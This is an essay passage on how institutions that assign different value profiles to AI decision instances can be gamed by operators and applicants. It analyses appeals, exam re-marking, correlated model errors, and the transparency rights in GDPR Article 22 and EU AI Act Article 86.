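Suppose a regulator randomly gives each of 100 equally large lenders a profile, so that about 60 would approve a certain borderline loan. Half of the lenders would rather be strict, and the other half keep whatever they get. If lenders can restart the system and draw again, up to three draws in total, those that want a strict profile get one 78 percent of the time, and the overall approval rate falls from 60 to about 41 percent. If they can rewrite the instructions, it falls to 30 percent. Clinics that earn money from each prescription would also shift the assigned mix towards the one they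 want, but in their case approvals would rise.

Whether this is wrong depends partly on whose decision it is. A lender risks its own money, so it may reasonably prefer caution as long as it obeys the law and borrowers can go elsewhere. A benefits office administers criteria that the legislature chose, and a strict profile adopted to save money could deny people benefits they are legally entitled to. A clinic has some freedom in how it treats patients, but not when it certifies them as unfit for work on behalf of a public insurer.

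An operator can set a policy by announcing its priorities before anyone applies, but if it changes them after seeing which applicants would succeed, it is much closer to Fackrell's roulette player. Even legitimate choices can add up to systemic rejection if every lender prefers caution.

Sometimes the operator and the applicant want the same thing. Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours* describes a Texas lawsuit against the federal government over a rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases. Texas filed in a single-judge division at 1:51 p.m., the government joined Texas in asking for the rule's removal at 2:59, and the judge granted much of the request at 6:29. Nobody opposed the suit, so an appeal was unlikely. Similarly, neither a clinic with a lenient profile nor a patient who wants a prescription will complain, although an insurer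 or the public may bear the cost.

This problem is common in credit ratings, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can approach several agencies. Even if each agency applies its standards honestly, the ratings that companies choose to publish will be too generous. If three agencies' ratings differ from the truth by independent errors with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale, the highest of the three is about 0.85 steps too high on average.

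Companies can also look for a more agreeable auditor. US securities rules allow a listed company to change auditors, but it has to disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the old one. Operators could have a similar duty when they change a profile.

### Defences and their costs

An office can assign each application at random after it is submitted, so applicants can't aim for a lenient instance even if they know which ones are lenient. Random assignment is expensive for courts. Vladeck notes in *18. The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions* that many districts use it even though their judges have to travel regularly to hear cases. AI instances don't travel, so an office would lose little except the option of sending certain cases to specialised instances.

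Changes to a submitted case need a separate rule. A plaintiff could file a narrow suit with a chosen judge and later add a request for a nationwide order. *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) suggests sending such a case back for random assignment if the change comes within 30 days or before significant steps in the case. A benefits office should instead keep an amended application with the same instance. The first assignment was already random, and reassigning the application would let applicants get a new random assignment just by adding a page.

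To stop people from opening new accounts to draw another profile, the office can give each person one lasting assignment or, equivalently, seed the draw with the person's identity. This requires reliable identity checks, which may exclude people without documents. It also means that a person who draws an unfavourable profile keeps it. Fixing the assignment for only one claim would prevent most shopping without binding the person to the same profile for life.

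A lasting assignment at one office doesn't stop someone from trying other offices. Preventing this requires a shared record of earlier decisions, and the main danger of such a record is that later decision-makers will defer to earlier ones. Suppose the job applicant whom 40 in 100 employers would accept applies to employers who can see any earlier refusal, and half of those who would have accepted then refuse. The chance of ten refusals rises from 0.6 percent to 8 percent. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a related concern, that forwarding scores from one firm to the next stops people from improving their results through effort. A safer record would show only that an office has already decided the case and which instance decided it, leaving out the outcome. Where people are entitled to try several decision-makers, as in hiring, there should be no shared record.

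#### Secrecy and the right to reasons

The office could also keep its profiles secret, but stable profiles are hard to hide. One application with late documents is enough to show how an instance treats them, and it will treat later cases of the same kind the same way. A consultant who files hundreds of applications would soon know every instance well, while a first-time applicant would know nothing. Secrecy could therefore increase the advantage of people who can pay for help.

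Keeping the profile secret also conflicts with an applicant's right to know the grounds of a decision. A refusal letter that cites a missed deadline reveals that the instance puts deadlines first. If the office omits the reason to keep the profile secret, the applicant has nothing to check or dispute.

The office can avoid most of this conflict by keeping only the next assignment secret. It can publish the profiles, the share of cases each one handles and the reasons for every decision, as long as nobody can predict or choose which instance will get an application. Courts that assign cases at random work this way, since everyone knows who the judges are and can read their rulings. Van Tatenhove also recommends that courts publish their assignment rules, because public confidence depends on transparency.

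Published profiles let applicants tailor what they write. Hedden and Raghavan discuss an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which this kind of gaming works best against a single evaluation. With several evaluations, a trick that raises one score leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises them all. An applicant who exaggerates their need might persuade the 60 instances that put need first, but sending the document on time would satisfy all 100. This protection disappears if applicants can choose their instance, because they can then tailor the application to one profile.

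#### Controlling the operators

Measures against applicants don't restrain an operator that controls its own instructions. An outside body, such as a regulator, could assign the profiles and prevent operators from changing them. The federal courts show that this body needs binding authority. But it would also have power over the whole mix of values, which it might abuse. McConnell (2025) makes this kind of objection to the court reforms in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, arguing that critics simply disliked the Texas rulings and turned to an "unelected, unaccountable" bureaucracy. Outside control also weakens accountability, because a lender can blame the regulator for a profile the lender didn't choose.

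Operators could instead keep control but submit to audits of every configuration change. They would record each change to the instructions, model version or settings, and the reason for it. Restarts should count as changes, since an operator could otherwise keep restarting the system until it got a profile it liked. An auditor could run the same contested cases before and after each change, so that an operator couldn't pass off a stricter profile as a routine update. The audits would delay updates, and operators may put off useful ones to avoid the tests.

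Without such records, statistics would rarely identify the operator responsible. A single lender with a strict profile may have drawn it by chance, because 40 percent of draws are strict. Among 20 lenders, the draw should produce about 12 lenient profiles, and the chance of 5 or fewer is roughly 0.2 percent. An auditor who found only 5 could be fairly sure that some of the lenders had been shopping but couldn't tell which.

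## Can an appeal to a differently profiled instance correct the luck of the draw?

The neighbour whose late document went to a deadline-first instance could appeal instead of secretly applying again. An appeal is a second decision that the rules allow, so the office controls who hears it and what the reviewer may change.

An appeal can correct errors, such as a misread date, or keep decisions within a reasonable range by checking whether any acceptable set of priorities supports the answer. Neither check would help the refused neighbour, because the instance read the file correctly and applied a priority the office had approved. Only a second draw from the available profiles could help, and how such draws affect the office's decisions overall depends on who gets them.

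### The arithmetic of a second draw

Suppose all 40 refused applicants appeal, and an instance with a newly drawn profile decides each appeal once. As when refused applicants resubmit under fresh sampling, 24 succeed and total approvals rise from 60 to 84. The total no longer matches that of the human officers, because nobody appeals against an approval.

The office could instead decide every case again and use the second answer. Then 24 of the 40 refusals would become approvals, and 24 of the 60 approvals would become refusals. Approvals would stay at 60, but each outcome would depend on the second draw instead of the first.

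A second profile could also review every case, with a third breaking ties. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, a 64.8 percent approval rate. The first two profiles disagree 48 percent of the time, so the average case takes about 2.5 decisions.

If the office picks the second profile because it disagrees with the first, appeals reverse nearly every refusal. A refusal stands only if every profile supports it, so even an application that one profile in 100 would approve succeeds on appeal. If a profile that disagreed also reviewed each approval, every late-document decision would flip, and approvals would fall to 40.

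| Review system | Late applications approved | Chance that two identical applicants get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 60% | 48% |
| One new profile for each refused applicant | 84% | 27% |
| New profile decides every case again | 60% | 48% |
| Every case reviewed, third profile breaks ties | 64.8% | 46% |
| Every refusal sent to a profile that disagrees | 100% | 0% |

The last column is the chance that two identical applicants get different outcomes. It equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share approved and the applicants' draws are independent. At q = 0.6 this is 48 percent, regardless of the number of review stages. An appeal can therefore make identical applicants' outcomes more equal only by moving the approval rate away from the human rate.

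Like secret retries, appeals favour the people who use them. Applicants who would appeal against a refusal have an 84 percent chance of approval, while everyone else still has a 60 percent chance.

Appeals have a different effect when the number of places is fixed. Suppose the budget covers 60 of the 100 applicants, and the office picks at random among those it has approved. If everyone who is refused appeals, 84 applicants end up approved for the 60 places. Each applicant's overall chance is back at 60 percent, so the appeals have cost money without improving anyone's chances. If only half of the applicants would appeal a refusal, their chance of a place is 70 percent and everyone else's is 50 percent.

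Court systems usually make decisions more consistent by sending appeals to a higher body whose rulings bind the judges below. A benefits office could do the same with one permanent reviewer. If that reviewer puts need first, all 40 appeals succeed, and if it puts the deadline first, they all fail. Once its rulings bind the other instances, every late applicant gets the same answer, which removes the luck but also turns the office back into a uniform model.

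### Deciding afresh or checking for unreasonable answers

In law, a standard of review sets how much a reviewer must defer to the first answer. Under some standards the reviewer ignores that answer and decides afresh, while under deferential ones the reviewer overturns it only if no reasonable decision-maker could hold it.

Suppose the office refuses 45 people, and all of them appeal. Forty are the late applicants who drew deadline-first instances. The other five clearly qualify, but an instance misread their income. A reviewer with a newly drawn profile, who decides afresh and reads the files correctly, reverses the five mistakes and, on average, 24 of the late refusals. A deferential reviewer reverses only the five mistakes.

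The deferential standard therefore keeps the 60–40 split and gives late applicants who appeal no advantage over those who don't. But it leaves the differences in values untouched, so it doesn't correct the refused neighbour's bad luck.

A judge has to imagine what reasonable colleagues might think, but an AI office can run the corrected file through all 100 profiles and count how many support the refusal. It can also check whether the instance followed its own profile. If a need-first instance refuses the late document, the office can treat the refusal as an error because it contradicts that instance's recorded policy, even though 40 other instances would agree with the refusal.

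### Marking and re-marking exams

Exam marking in England uses both standards. Ofqual (2019), the exams regulator, describes an essay on the border between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge of an earthquake's effects. If some examiners give it 7 marks and others 8, it is hard to call either mark an error, though other marks could still be plainly wrong.

Students who challenged an exam grade used to get something close to a second draw. Ofqual's *Making a mark* (2014) acknowledged that students near a grade boundary who received a new grade usually did so because a second examiner's judgment had replaced the first's. Marks could also go down, so a student who was content with a grade had little reason to challenge it.

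Since 2016, exam boards have had to tell reviewers not to change a mark unless there is a clear marking error, and to monitor whether reviewers comply, as the exam board OCR explains in *"New era in fairness" for marking reviews* (2016). An Ofqual official quoted in Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* said the old practice had been unfair to students who didn't seek a review. The same imbalance raises approvals to 84 in the benefits office.

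A critic writing in FE News points out that, under the new standard, a student can get a B from a legitimate mark of 65 even though other examiners would, just as legitimately, have given an A. The review finds no error and confirms the B. Ofqual replies that a higher mark would give some students an unfair "second bite of the cherry". That is a good reason not to give a fresh mark only to students who ask for one, but the student's grade still depends on who marked the paper first.

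That dependence can be large. According to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*, the chance of getting the "definitive" grade was just over 50 percent in English literature and just over 62 percent in history, compared with more than 85 percent in physics. These figures are for individual papers, and a full qualification usually combines several. If neighbouring marks can be equally legitimate, a grade that differs from the definitive one isn't always a mistake.

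The deferential standard works only if reviewers can tell errors from differences of opinion. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) concluded from a study of the 2016 reviews that examiners could do this, and marks stayed the same in more than half of the reviews. But the official quoted in Schools Week was disappointed that boards hadn't done enough to end the old practices. An AI office would have to test whether its reviewing instances follow the standard, not just instruct them to.

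A fixed tolerance is easier to apply. In Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), one of the four processes tested keeps the original mark whenever the second mark is within, for example, three marks of it. But if an examiner's addition is out by two marks, the mistake stays. Counting how many profiles would support a decision has the same weakness. An instance might refuse a late application because it wrongly thinks the applicant lives abroad, while 40 profiles would still support a refusal on the correct facts. The reviewer therefore has to check the reason as well as the answer, and send the case back if the reason was wrong.

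In double marking, two examiners mark every script independently, and the final mark combines theirs. The *Review of double marking research* (2014) explains that combining marks allows for legitimate differences of opinion and the possibility that a student has no single true score. If examiners' marks for an essay have a standard deviation of 2, the average of two independent marks has a standard deviation of about 1.4. This reduction benefits every student, including those who would never have asked for a review.

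A benefits office can't average an approval and a refusal. If the law allowed an outcome in between, such as starting the benefit a month later, two instances with different profiles could compromise as two examiners do.

### Appeals that miss the strictest decision-makers

Even error correction depends on who asks for it. Ofqual's *GCSE, AS and A level marking reviews and appeals* (2016) reports average review fees of £31 per GCSE unit and about £45 per A level unit, which boards charged only if they found no error. Sherwood, a critic of exam marking, notes in *Tes* that in one year reviewers corrected 38.8 percent of the GCSE, AS and A level marks they reviewed, but 97.1 percent of marks were never reviewed. Schools probably challenge the most doubtful marks, so the error rate among the rest should be lower, but those errors stay on students' certificates.

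US immigration courts have a worse version of this problem. Some judges are up to three times as likely as colleagues in the same court to order deportation. Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, found that the appeals process did not correct these differences, because appeal bodies were no more likely to reverse the harsher judges' orders. He told Stanford News (2015) that harsher judges are also less patient and issue orders quickly, which leaves immigrants less time to find a lawyer who could appeal. Hausman concludes that appeal bodies rarely see harsh judges' orders against people who had no lawyer at the start.

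Suppose a harsh judge and a patient judge each hear 100 similar cases, and the harsh judge orders 60 deportations while the patient judge orders 20. If only 20 percent of the harsh judge's orders are appealed, compared with 60 percent of the patient judge's, each judge faces 12 appeals. If a quarter of those succeed, each judge has three orders overturned. The totals fall to 57 and 17, so the appeals leave the gap at 40.

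Hausman's data cover deportation orders in general, not just asylum decisions. He suggests, among other things, closer review of judges who refuse to postpone a hearing, and translated forms. A simpler option for a benefits office, since AI review is inexpensive, is to check every refusal for errors without waiting for the applicant to ask. That would reach people who don't know they can appeal, and because the check is deferential, it wouldn't change the 60–40 split.

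### Second medical opinions

Patients who ask another doctor are usually seeking advice, and they keep the decision. Among the physicians tested by Chandak and colleagues, 18 to 7 was a typical split. On such a case, the chance that two randomly chosen physicians disagree is

2 × (18 × 7) / (25 × 24) = 0.42

If two doctors agree on the facts but recommend different options, the patient learns that the answer depends on priorities and can apply their own. So an adviser chosen because it disagrees is useful to a patient, although choosing an appeal reviewer that way in a benefits office would reverse almost every refusal. The patient should hear the opposing view whichever option the first adviser recommended, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same answer.

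A second opinion works more like a one-sided appeal when the patient needs a doctor's consent. If 40 percent of surgeons would perform an operation, a patient who wants it has a 64 percent chance of finding a willing surgeon in two visits. Surgeons who decline can't send the patient to someone more cautious. Being able to try a second surgeon is a benefit of having several doctors if the operation is a reasonable choice, but it makes the patient worse off if the surgeons who decline have spotted a danger that the others missed.

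### Two personas on one model

If a need-first reviewer and a deadline-first instance are personas on the same base model, they are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way, so the reviewer may miss the instance's mistakes. Models from different companies share many errors, and two personas on one model probably share more.

Let e be the chance that an instance misreads a file, and φ the correlation between the two instances' errors. If the first instance has made a mistake, the reviewer makes one too with probability

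e + φ(1 − e)

If each instance has an error rate of 5 percent, a reviewer whose errors are independent of the first instance's would repeat only 1 in 20 of its mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average Kohli measured among nine different models, the reviewer would repeat about 42 percent. About two of the five applicants whose income an instance misread would then lose their appeals as well.

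Changing the persona therefore changes priorities that weren't mistaken and leaves any misreading of the facts in place. An office that wants to find errors should use a different base model, check the original documents or have a person review the case. Applicants know their own income, so they can also point out a wrong figure if the office tells them which facts it used.

Whether the reviewer should see the first decision depends on the standard of review. A reviewer that decides afresh should not see it, since it could influence the second answer. Ofqual's 2015 research included a "clean" re-mark, in which the examiner saw none of the original marks. A deferential reviewer has to see the first decision and its reasons, because it is checking them.

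### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decisions, as it probably would for a public benefits office, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so the exact right to a human reviewer depends on it.

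Review by another AI instance is not human intervention. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, the reviewer must be a natural person who has the power to examine the result on its merits and change it, and who actually uses that power. If such a person reviews the result before the office issues its decision, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

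A caseworker who signs whatever the second instance recommends doesn't meet this test either. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority, cites EU guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply automated results without influencing them, the decisions still count as solely automated. In late 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also applied Article 22 to automated credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA, where a lender's decision depends heavily on the score. An office might therefore come under Article 22 even if a person formally makes the final decision.

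Human intervention doesn't remove the luck of the draw. If each of the 40 refused applicants gets a randomly chosen human officer who decides the case again from scratch, 24 of them succeed, the same number as with a newly drawn AI profile. A human who could only correct errors would leave the original split unchanged, but it is less clear that this person would have the power over the merits that Helbing describes.

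The rules may also change, because the European Commission has proposed a Digital Omnibus that would revise EU digital law. The EDPB's *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking* lists a 2026 joint opinion on it from the EU's data protection bodies. An office should check the current wording of Article 22 before relying on it.

### Explanation under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. They can request this from the operator if it based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those that assess people's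 creditworthiness.

In a legal opinion for the Austrian government, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) interpret Article 86 of the AI Act as somewhat broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, it covers in principle any use of AI that can substantially influence the result, so human involvement alone doesn't remove the duty to explain.

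Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's timetable as amended in July 2026, which keeps August 2026 as the general starting date and does not postpone Article 86. However, legislators did postpone the rules on which systems count as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For benefits and credit systems, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. Until December 2027, an operator could argue that its system isn't yet legally high-risk and that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

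Some operators will also have to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, though this duty is in the postponed part of the Act. The law firm DLA Piper notes that these assessments must describe complaint mechanisms and human oversight.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the original decision, so a second AI decision doesn't satisfy it. The article doesn't require a human to write the explanation, so an AI instance could presumably draft it, with the operator responsible for its content. For the refused neighbour, the main elements of the decision would include the missed deadline. They should arguably also include the random assignment to an instance that puts deadlines first, since the Act's recitals say that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Without knowing about the assignment, the neighbour can't tell whether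 there is an error to contest or only an unlucky draw.
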